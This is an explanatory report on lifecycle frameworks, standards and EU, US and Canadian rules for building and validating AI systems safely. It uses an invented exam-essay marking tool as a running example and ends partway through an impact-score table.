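# Lifecycle frameworks for building, testing and validating AI systems safely

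## What a lifecycle framework is and why AI needs one

A lifecycle framework for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out what an organisation should do, record and decide at each stage of an AI system's existence, from the first idea to retirement. It is meant to prevent harm or catch it early by scheduling each task for a time when the result can still change the system. Much of the vocabulary comes from two standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, defines the terms. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 5338, describes the life cycle processes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 5338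 unchanged.

### Systems, models and the organisations behind them

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces forecasts, recommendations, decisions or other content for objectives that people have set. A model is one part of such a system, surrounded by ordinary software, and represents some piece of the world mathematically or logically. ISO/IEC 5338 covers both machine learning models, which have learned from data how to compute their outputs, and heuristic models, which contain rules or probabilities that people wrote from their own knowledge.

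Suppose an examination board uses a company's tool to mark school essays. The model takes in text and returns a mark. The system also includes the scanner that turns handwriting into text, the database of results and the screen where an examiner can overrule the tool. If the scanner misses the last page of an essay, the mark will be wrong however good the model is, so evidence about the model alone is never enough to show that the system works.

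The company in this example is the provider, because it develops the system, or commissions its development, and supplies it under its own name. The board is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act groups them with several other roles under the word "operator" and gives each role its own duties. A deployer that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system can become its provider, according to JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood adds that the classification depends on the facts, not only on what a contract says, and that one organisation can hold both roles for the same system.

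### What it adds to principles and to a final test

A principle such as fairness sets a goal but does not specify who should pursue it, when, or how to measure progress. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) addressed this by mapping eight components of AI governance onto four lifecycle stages from a model by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In this mapping, six of the eight components involve work at every stage.

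Fairness shows why AI needs a lifecycle framework. Under ISO/IEC 5338, engineers choose a fairness metric when they write the system's requirements. When they prepare the training data, they check for imbalance across attributes such as gender and ethnicity. Deleting those attributes is often insufficient, because other data, such as the name of a school in the essay example, can act as a proxy for them. After release, the organisation continues to monitor fairness, among other properties. Different people do these jobs, months or years apart, and they could not work out from a list of principles when to do each one.

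A single test before release has a different weakness. It comes after the choices that most affect the result, such as which essays to train on, and before the tool has been used in a real examination. It also depends on earlier work, because a system can't be tested against requirements that nobody has written. Even a good result can become outdated. The Australian government's guidance page *Monitor* calls monitoring critical because changes in a system's inputs and surroundings can degrade it and lead to harm.

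Following a lifecycle framework does not guarantee that an AI system is safe. ISO/IEC 5338 does not prescribe a particular lifecycle. An organisation conforms by carrying out every process, activity and task in the standard, or by justifying in writing why any it omits are irrelevant. An organisation that writes persuasive justifications could therefore probably conform without careful engineering.

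### The stages

ISO/IEC 22989 divides the lifecycle into eight stages. In the first, inception, the organisation weighs the need, the risks and the interests of the people involved, and decides whether to build an AI system or a conventional one. During design and development, it sets requirements, prepares data and builds a working model. For the essay tool, the company collects marked essays, checks their quality and trains several candidate models. During verification and validation, it gathers evidence that the tool meets its requirements and suits its use. Deployment then moves the tool onto the board's computers and into its working routines. The model may run there in a different format from the one its developers worked with, which is one reason why testing on a developer's machine is not enough.

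Four stages follow release. Operation and monitoring covers the tool's daily work, including incident reporting. Continuous validation repeatedly checks that the model still performs acceptably. In re-evaluation, the organisation considers what it has learned and whether the system needs to change. Development and deployment may repeat many times as the organisation fixes faults and issues updates. Retirement ends the system's use. For an AI system, this includes disposing of data, here real pupils' essays, in a way that respects privacy and any rules on how long the board must keep them.

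The order is looser than this account suggests. The stages in ISO/IEC 5338 reflect dependencies, such as the need to build a function before verifying or deploying it. Otherwise, they can overlap, repeat and run backwards, as when a team returns to design after a poor test result. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) adapts the standard's stages for medical devices and points out that several versions of a product can exist at once, each at its own stage. The board might be marking this summer's papers with the second version of its tool while the company tests the third and collects essays for the fourth. A record that lists a single stage for the whole system would then be wrong about two of the versions.

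The number of stages in a lifecycle framework is a convention. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025) has eleven stages in four phases and requires formal approval before full-scale development. The lifecycle in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) starts with a "value proposition" stage for assessing whether an AI component would bring a net benefit over existing practice. Frameworks also place the same work in different stages. ISO/IEC 22989 treats replacing a model with a better one as part of retirement, while *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) treats it as maintenance. It is therefore more useful to compare the work two frameworks require than their stage names.

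The two ISO/IEC standards disagree on one important point, which is when a system needs continuous validation. The example lifecycle in ISO/IEC 22989 includes it as a stage only for systems with continuous learning, meaning systems that keep training while in use. ISO/IEC 5338 rightly removes that condition, because a model that never changes can still become wrong. ISO/IEC 22989, the older standard, also predates most of the current vocabulary of generative AI. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), addresses that subject, but its European edition is listed for publication in March 2027.

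### Why processes for ordinary software fall short

Software engineers had lifecycle standards long before AI systems became common, and most of what those standards require still applies. In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) endorse the rule that most software work is not specific to AI, because collecting data, testing and maintenance are familiar jobs. New processes are therefore justified only where AI differs from other software. ISO/IEC 5338 lists eight such differences, four of which disrupt conventional practice the most.

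A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data and stores it in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Programmers can find mistakes in ordinary software by reading the code, but reading a model's parameters seldom reveals whether they are right. ISO/IEC 5338 describes a model that seemed to recognise wolves well but had learned to detect snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in a winter landscape. Reviewing the code would not have revealed this fault, but testing the model on pictures from a different source could have. Because a model's behaviour depends on its training data, an organisation needs to keep the two together to reproduce or audit that behaviour.

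**Probabilistic outputs.** If a program that sorts numbers puts two of them in the wrong order, it has a bug. Levene and colleagues contrast this with a classifier that computes the probability that an input belongs to class A and chooses A whenever that probability exceeds a set threshold. One wrong choice does not invalidate such a model, because developers judge it by its accuracy, the proportion of choices that are correct. A requirement for the model therefore has to specify a rate under stated conditions. An overall rate can hide poor performance on a particular group. If the essay tool agrees with human examiners on 850 of 900 essays by pupils writing in their first language, but on only 50 of 100 by pupils writing in a second language, its overall agreement rate is still 90 per cent.

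Ordinary software can also become outdated as its surroundings change, but ISO/IEC 5338 treats decay in an AI model as something an organisation can measure by checking inputs and outputs. It distinguishes two kinds. Data drift is a change over time in a system's inputs compared with its training data. A system that marks exam essays would face it if pupils began typing essays they used to write by hand. Concept drift is a change over time in the correct output for a given input. If the exam board revises its marking scheme to give more credit for argument and less for spelling, the same essay deserves a different mark. The board can detect data drift from the incoming essays alone, but it needs fresh marks from human examiners to detect concept drift reliably. A frozen model that receives the same kind of essays will keep producing the same spread of marks, even after the new scheme has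 made those marks wrong.

Developers of AI systems often write a requirement, demonstrate a prototype and revise the requirement based on what they see. Use then reveals situations that nobody foresaw. Granlund and colleagues describe makers of conventional medical software working iteratively too, so ISO/IEC 5338 overstates the difference when it contrasts AI development with the fixed, well-defined requirements of traditional software. In their account, systems that keep learning after release are a bigger problem. Controls on medical devices are designed for a fairly static level of risk and require manufacturers to validate a change before it reaches patients. Continuous learning can change the device without pausing for validation.

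The other four differences on the list are that AI systems can act without a person, heuristic models rely on expert knowledge, many staff are new to the technology and may trust it too much, and it is hard to explain what a model does.

### How ISO/IEC 5338 is organised

In ISO/IEC 5338, a process is a body of work with a stated purpose and expected outcomes, and it may run during several stages. Of the standard's 33 processes, two concern agreements between buyers and suppliers, six concern the organisation as a whole, eight concern project management, and seventeen are technical. The standard builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems in general, and it sorts its processes by how far they depart from those two older standards.

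Generic processes, such as managing infrastructure and integrating components, are the same as in the older standards. Modified processes add, remove or change some element. Often the modification is only extra guidance, as with verification, which keeps its conventional activities and gains advice on statistical testing. Other modifications widen a process's scope, so that acquisition includes buying data and maintenance includes retraining a model. Only three processes are AI-specific, with no direct basis in the older standards: knowledge acquisition (gathering what the developers need to know about the subject), AI data engineering and continuous validation.

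A company with sound software procedures can keep most of them, but it needs to check each one, because an old procedure can look complete and still leave out the data that the AI system's behaviour depends on.

### Verification, validation and a confusing word

Verification means gathering evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation means gathering evidence that it achieves its intended use in its real setting. Levene and colleagues repeat an established formula that validation addresses whether the developers are building the right product, and verification whether they are building the product right.

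Verification requirements can be very exact. An annex to ISO/IEC 5338 describes a system that finds defects in wind turbine blades by marking regions for people to inspect. The system might go into operation, for example, if the marked regions contain at least 95 per cent of the defects and make up no more than 20 per cent of all regions. The same annex, which draws on a large collection of AI projects, gives no example of validation, perhaps partly because the template for describing the projects had no stage for it. But validation also needs evidence from the real setting, which developers cannot get by computing a percentage from stored data.

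The essay tool can pass verification and still fail validation. Under its requirements, it must give a mark within two points of a senior examiner's on 90 per cent of typed practice essays. The company tests it on 1,000 such essays and it reaches 93 per cent, so it passes verification. The board then runs a trial in a real examination, where pupils write by hand, cross out sentences and run out of time. Agreement falls to 70 per cent, and examiners spend longer correcting the tool's marks than they used to spend marking the essays themselves. The company's figure was accurate, but the tool fails validation because its requirements covered typed practice essays instead of essays handwritten in an examination.

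Machine learning specialists use the word "validation" more narrowly. In ISO/IEC 22989, developers use validation data to compare candidate models and separate test data to assess the final one. The best of twenty candidates probably owes part of its score to luck with the essays used to compare them, so a fair estimate requires essays that played no part in the choice. In ISO/IEC 5338, both kinds of data serve verification, so a developer can use all the validation data and still not have validated the system in the broader sense.

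The NPL report by Levene and colleagues treats test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as a cycle that runs alongside design, development and deployment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) likewise matches test methods to risks across the whole lifecycle. But the NPL report uses "validation" of AI to mean evaluating the model before deployment to ensure that its predictions are accurate, which ISO/IEC 5338 would mostly count as verification. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* uses "testing and validation" in much the same way, for deciding that a model performs well enough to deploy. A provider who tells an examination board that its tool is "validated" may therefore mean that it tried the tool in real examinations, measured its accuracy on stored essays or selected one model over another. The board has to find out which essays the provider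 used, who wrote them and under what conditions.

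## Choosing a framework and finding out what the law requires

An organisation that wants to build AI safely can find dozens of published frameworks, but it can't choose freely among them because some are laws. The ones it is most likely to come across are a voluntary risk framework from the US government, two international standards, the EU's AI Act and NPL's life cycle. Their content overlaps a good deal, and they differ more in whom they bind and how much they leave the organisation to decide.

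### Voluntary frameworks and a certifiable standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. Levene and colleagues summarise its four functions in the NPL report. Govern concerns how the whole organisation handles risk. Map establishes the context of a particular system, Measure analyses and monitors its risks, and Manage directs resources to the risks that matter most.

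For the essay tool, the company would use Govern to decide who may stop a release. Under Map, it would record that pupils' university places depend on the marks and that some pupils write in a second language. Under Measure, it would calculate the tool's agreement with human examiners separately for the second-language pupils. If the tool did worse on their essays, the company would decide under Manage whether to delay the release or send those essays to a person.

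NIST does not specify how large a gap is too large, because the framework leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. NIST also does not certify anyone against the framework, so a company that says it follows the framework may have anything from a thorough programme to a single spreadsheet. NIST gives more detail in a companion playbook and in profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular subject. It published a generative AI profile in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

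ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and internal audits through which an organisation directs its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The standard is voluntary, although a large customer can make certification a condition of sale. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI work, within a scope the organisation sets, and not the quality of its products, so a certified company could still sell a tool that misreads handwriting.

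ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, and contains recommendations rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It is probably more useful than ISO/IEC 42001 to someone about to run a risk assessment, because it lists sources of risk specific to AI and has an annex that relates risk management to the stages of the life cycle. An organisation can use it to carry out the AI risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

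NPL's life cycle is also voluntary. Levene and colleagues divide it into three layers, each with its own output. Risk analysis produces a risk register, which is a running list of the risks found and the decisions taken about them. Software engineering produces a working AI system. Measurement then checks that system against chosen metrics for properties such as privacy and fairness. A team can move between the layers in either direction, as it can between the stages in ISO/IEC 5338.

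Levene and colleagues single out the NIST framework for the risk layer instead of writing their own, so an organisation can use it alongside the NPL report. The report's distinctive contribution is the measurement layer. It proposes metrics for technical principles such as robustness and for socio-technical ones such as fairness, but not for social ones such as accountability. The metrics therefore can't establish who is accountable to a pupil when the essay tool gives a wrong mark.

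### NIST's draft successor

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which here is NIST's term for its AI work in general, not for AI that surpasses human ability. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page revised in September 2026, uses the phrase this way and lists the existing AI framework under it. The illustration accompanying the draft's announcement names the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

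According to a later status note in the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the revision is partly a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An organisation that relies on version 1.0 for any of these subjects should write the relevant checks into its own policy, so that they do not depend on the wording of a later edition. Comments may also change the draft, so for now version 1.0 is the safer basis for procedures that have to last through a project.

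### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, depend on risk as well as role. The heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those classed as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or because EU product law requires an outside body to assess a product and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so a tool that marks school exams would almost certainly be high-risk.

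The core requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, and the provider must ensure that its system meets them. Under Article 17, the provider must also have a quality management system, which is the set of documented policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control the quality of what it makes.

| Article | The provider's duty | An example for the essay tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Find, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Consider what happens if tired examiners accept every mark unread |
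| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Collect handwritten essays from the kinds of school that will use the tool |
| 11: technical documentation | Before release, write the file that lets an authority judge compliance, then keep it current | Explain how the company chose its training essays and its model |
| 12: record-keeping | Build the system to log events automatically | Log the version behind each mark and every examiner's correction |
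| 13: information for deployers | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | Warn the board that accuracy falls on untidy handwriting |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Show the examiner the essay beside the proposed mark |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Test whether a sentence hidden in an essay can trick the model into giving full marks |
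| 17: quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and incidents, and assign responsibilities | Name the manager who approves each new version |

Article 9 also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, who make up most of the people this tool marks. Deployers have separate and lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system in use and keep its logs.

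Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand. The Act does not set those thresholds, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that requires 90 per cent agreement with examiners and one that requires 80 per cent could therefore both claim to comply. Harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, are supposed to narrow this range. An organisation that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules that the standard covers. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself create that presumption.

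### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties have not yet started to apply. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's notice, reports that the regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

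The Society for Computers and Law's report *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education, employment, biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control among the areas with the 2027 date. It gives lifts and toys as examples of products with the 2028 date. The essay tool falls under education, so it has until 2 December 2027.

Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the law firm COBALT, the transparency duties in Article 50, which include marking AI-generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that new bans also took effect on 2 December, covering systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

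A provider that lawfully supplied at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. It must then meet all of them, including the formal conformity assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final date even if their design hasn't changed. Orrick gives that date as 2 August 2030.

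Suppose the company sells the second version of its tool to one examination board in June 2027. It could supply that version to ten more boards in 2028 under the old rules. If the third version uses a different kind of model and first goes on sale in 2028, it would probably have to comply fully with the new rules. A version that uses the same model retrained on newer essays is harder to classify. Under the regulation's preamble, the answer depends on whether the change is "significant", but the preamble gives no measure of significance, so the company should write down its reasoning when it makes the change.

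The amendment changed some duties as well as the dates. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this legal basis to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class. An examination board could use it to check whether the tool marks one ethnic group more harshly. Orrick notes, however, that the board would first have to consider synthetic or less sensitive data, and that the provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red, so it is convenient for checking an article's current wording before relying on an older summary.

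### The argument over the delay

The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the postponement mainly by pointing to delays in the technical standards, the national authorities that supervise the Act and the arrangements for assessing conformity. Without these, in the legislators' view, providers would have faced much higher costs, and countries might have applied the same rules differently. This concern is reasonable for duties as open-ended as those in Articles 9 and 15. For example, a small company that guesses at an "appropriate" level of accuracy in 2026 may have to repeat its tests when a standard appears in 2028.

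One argument against the postponement is that it delays safeguards for the people the duties protect. It lasts sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products, so a pupil whose exam is marked by a machine in the summer of 2027 will not have any of the safeguards in the table under this law. Organisations can start on most of the duties without waiting for a standard. For example, a provider can keep logs, write honest instructions and check whether its training essays resemble the ones the tool will mark. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have also paid for work that their competitors can now put off.

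The exemption for existing systems makes the delay matter more than its length suggests. A later deadline lets more designs reach the market under the old rules, and each can stay there as long as it doesn't change. An unchanged model can still decay through data drift or concept drift, so under the exemption a provider may have a reason to leave it alone just when it needs substantial work.

The case for delay depends on whether the extra time produces usable standards and guidance. The Commission is due to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product law by 1 August 2027. Its guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The legislators state that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, but if the standards are late again, the same argument could be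 used to justify another postponement. An organisation that plans to sell a high-risk system in 2028 should start work now from the text of the Act's articles.

### Why the frameworks do not follow the stages of development

None of the main frameworks sets out in one place what a developer should do when collecting essays for training. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how the frameworks are organised. NIST's is organised by function, the AI Act by risk and role, and ISO/IEC 42001 by the steps of a management cycle, in which an organisation plans, acts, checks and improves. A single development stage can therefore involve several parts of each. Collecting the essays involves Map and Measure in the NIST framework, at least Articles 9, 10 and 11 of the Act, and whatever data controls the company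 has adopted under ISO/IEC 42001.

Batzolis and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that none of the three indicates how its requirements relate to particular stages. ISO/IEC 42001 has a group of controls for the AI life cycle, and Article 11 of the Act requires documentation before release. But these references are scattered, and a team could not plan a project from them.

Batzolis and colleagues propose their own lifecycle for large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. It has 32 stages in four layers, with six stages for data, nine for the model, five for its distribution and twelve for its application. They start a new stage where there is a change in who could attack the system, what an attacker could reach or how the attacker would get access. For instance, most lifecycles treat training on example answers and training on people's preferences between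 answers as one step. Their lifecycle separates the two because a dishonest data curator could corrupt the examples, while a dishonest evaluator could corrupt the preferences.

They then listed the provisions of the NIST framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, assigned each to the stages where it seemed most relevant, and grouped the results into nine categories. They also separated provisions that produce evidence, such as logging and reporting, from those that shape decisions, such as which data to use. The evidence-producing provisions were concentrated in the distribution and application layers, and the decision-shaping ones in the data and model layers. Regulators would therefore see most evidence about a system after its developers had made the choices that are hardest to reverse.

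The pattern is plausible, but it depends on how the provisions are sorted into stages. Batzolis and colleagues derived their model by analysis, not measurement, and they describe their rule for dividing stages as a guiding heuristic, so another team might place the same provisions differently. Article 11, for example, could belong to a late stage because it produces evidence that an authority may read late, or to an early one because the file has to cover how the provider designed the system and where its training data came from. The model also serves security, so it is useful for finding points where someone might poison the essay tool's training data, but less so for deciding whether the tool's marks are fair.

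MIT researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They analyzed AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using a large language model to judge which of six lifecycle stages each document covered. The stages come from an OECD classification and run from planning and design to operation and monitoring. References to risk were most frequent for deployment and for operation and monitoring, and less frequent for collecting and processing data.

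Five risks appeared at all six stages: security weaknesses, lack of capability or robustness, governance failures, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Risks to society at large and risks specific to the most advanced AI tended to appear rarely or at only a few stages. The MIT researchers conclude that governance concentrates on controls late in the lifecycle, and recommend more attention to risk when developers gather data.

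How often documents mention a risk is a weak guide to how strictly they control it. A law could have forty pages on deployment and one on data, yet its strictest rule could be about data. A language model may also assign a vague paragraph to the wrong stage. Still, two different methods support the same conclusion. An organisation that builds its checklist only from published frameworks should check the data stages carefully, because the frameworks may give it less help there than it needs.

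### A procedure for choosing

Most organisations need one document that sets out what they must achieve and another that puts the work in order. The steps below begin with the binding rules, because those limit every later choice.

1. **List the places where people will use the system or its output.** The AI Act can apply to a provider outside the EU, so a London company that sells its essay tool to a board in Dublin has to comply. In the United States the NIST framework is voluntary, but federal, state or sector law may impose duties of its own, and a contract can make the framework binding. Public bodies may have their own rules, as Australian government agencies do.

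2. **Establish the organisation's role for each system.** A provider needs the full list in Articles 9 to 15 and 17. A deployer needs its own shorter list, along with enough information from the provider to carry it out. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, so it should repeat this step before making large changes. A company that supplies a general-purpose model has separate duties under the Act.

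3. **Classify the use and keep the reasoning.** The Act allows a provider to conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that assessment before release and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can ask to see the assessment.

4. **Check the rules of the sector.** They may be more specific than any general framework. In a framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, covers human control, outside suppliers, testing and internal audit, and sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk. In the EU, makers of regulated products can often add the AI Act's quality management duties to the system they already run. Makers of machinery will meet AI requirements mainly through machinery law, because the 2026 amendment moved them there.

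5. **Look for relief based on size.** The amendment extends a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. Orrick explains that "small mid-cap" companies now share some concessions too, including simpler technical documentation and tailored limits on fines. They must have fewer than 750 employees, and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million.

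6. **Choose a lifecycle for the daily work and attach the duties to it.** A practical way to do this is a table with one row for each task and a column for each law or standard that requires it. For the essay company, ISO/IEC 5338 could supply the tasks and the AI Act the first column. ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework would guide the risk assessment, and EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for the Act, would help with Article 17. The company can leave certification under ISO/IEC 42001 until a customer asks for it. Any duty without a task beside it is work that nobody has yet planned.

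## Deciding whether to build the system

The first task in a lifecycle framework is deciding whether to build the system. Refusing is easiest at this point, before anyone has collected data, signed a contract or promised a launch date. The organisation states the system's purpose, lists the people it could affect, compares the system with alternatives that do not use AI, and assesses its impact. It then opens a risk register and sets the conditions under which it will stop the project.

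### Stating the purpose

A purpose such as "faster marking" is too vague to assess because it doesn't specify how accurate the marks must be. In an invented example of a usable statement, an examination board wants a tool to mark 100,000 essays a year by 16-year-olds on a scale of 0 to 20, with serious errors in fewer than 2 per cent of essays. The board defines a serious error as a mark more than 3 points away from the mark agreed by two human examiners. If the examiners agree on 12, the tool can give anything from 9 to 15 without making a serious error.

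Two per cent of 100,000 is still 2,000 pupils a year. Appeals would not reveal all of these errors, because a pupil whose mark is too high has no reason to complain. To count serious errors, the board would have to pay two examiners to mark each essay, so in practice it will estimate the rate from a sample.

In *Operationalising AI safety*, a report from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026) say a statement of purpose should also cover unintended uses. They want developers to define these, along with the setting and the constraints, before development begins. The board might rule out using the tool's marks to judge teachers, because two or three wrong marks could make a teacher with one small class look bad.

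### Listing the people affected, and asking them

Pupils come first on the list, and their circumstances differ. Some write in a second language, some have dyslexia, and some dictate their essays because of a disability. Examiners may lose paid work. Teachers may start to teach whatever the tool rewards, and colleges will rely on marks they had no part in producing. The list should also include the pupils whose old essays train the model, even though they will never sit this examination.

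Dash and colleagues recommend a formal process for consulting groups such as workers, grassroots organisations, marginalised communities and people whose data trained the model. The board could do this by showing sample marks to second-language pupils, disability groups and examiners, then recording each concern and what it changed in response.

They also warn that multinational companies tend to carry practices over from their home country and have little commercial reason to study the languages, cultures and power structures of low-priority markets. A tool trained on essays from British schools might treat a standard phrase in Indian English as a mistake. A board in Delhi would therefore need local essays to test the tool on and local teachers to help define a good essay.

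Dash and colleagues base this advice on published literature, interviews and discussions with experts. The advice is a good guide to whom to ask and what to ask them, but it doesn't establish how much harm consultation prevents, because it isn't based on a comparison of projects with and without consultation.

### Comparing the tool with doing without it

Canada's federal government makes its departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate decisions. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a document on the government's collaboration site, gives the wording of the questions. One is whether the department has considered processes without automation and, if so, why it prefers automation. Another is what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The listed answers are that the department could not deliver the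 service, or would deliver it late, at too high a cost, at lower quality or below its targets. All of these are losses, so a team that would lose nothing has to write that under "Other". The board should ask more neutrally what would happen next summer if it changed nothing.

To answer, it needs to know how accurate its present marking is. It could take 2,000 essays from last year, have two examiners agree on a mark for each, and compare that with the mark the pupil received. A tool that met the 2 per cent limit would be an improvement if 4 per cent of the original marks were serious errors, but it would roughly double the number of pupils with a badly wrong mark if the figure was 1 per cent.

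The board should then estimate the cost of ordinary remedies, such as paying examiners more, training them better or publishing results a week later. It could also have a person mark every essay and use the tool only to flag essays for a second look when its mark differs from the person's by more than 3. That would probably cost more than the present marking, so it makes sense only if the board's main aim is accuracy. The Canadian questionnaire also includes a question about a non-automated fallback in case the system is out of action for a long time. For a board with a fixed results day, a fallback means keeping enough examiners under contract, which reduces the savings that made the tool attractive.

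### Three instruments for assessing impact

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system could affect, how, and how badly. Work on it begins before the system is built. Governments have long used such assessments for environmental policy, and three instruments now apply the idea to AI.

| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | EU fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) |
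|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any organisation, voluntarily | Federal institutions, for automated decisions | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy high-risk AI |
| When | At points in the life cycle that the organisation chooses | At the start of design, before production, and then on a schedule | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| Result | A written account of benefits and harms | A score and one of four impact levels | A completed template, without a score |
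| Who receives it | Whoever the organisation decides | The public | A national supervisory authority |

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is guidance on impact assessments, so an organisation cannot be certified for following it. One part covers when to assess, who takes part, who approves the result, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review. Another covers the written assessment, which describes the system, its data and model, its setting, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. An organisation can use the guidance to carry out the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Of the three, it is the easiest to apply at the beginning, because it does not assume a public body or a particular legal system. But the organisation sets its own thresholds, and no outsider has to see the result.

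Canada's instrument is far more prescriptive. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Departments complete the assessment at the beginning of design and again before production, to check that their answers still describe the system they built.

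Article 27 of the EU's AI Act applies to the deployer, here the examination board. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text, which asks for six things:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
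- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The duty starts on 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

An examination board in the EU would very probably have to complete this assessment, either as a public body or as a private one providing a public service. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work, but an assessment from a country where pupils type their examinations would hardly help a board whose pupils write by hand. Article 27 requires the assessment only before deployment, which is too late for deciding whether to build the tool, so the board should draft its answers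 before it orders anything.

### A score for the marking tool

Canada's scoring needs two totals. The raw impact score, *R*, adds up the points from the risk questions, to a maximum of 169. The mitigation score, *M*, adds up the points for measures that manage those risks, to a maximum of 77. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, and the current score depends on which side of that line *M* falls:

- If *M* is below 61.6, the current score equals *R*.
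- If *M* is 61.6 or more, the current score is *R* minus 15 per cent, or 0.85 × *R*.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, then determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

The examination board's tool can illustrate the arithmetic, although the board is not a Canadian federal institution. The maximum for each area below is Canada's, but the points given to the tool are assumptions.

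| Risk area | Maximum | Assumed points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | Examinations attract public scrutiny |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company developed it |
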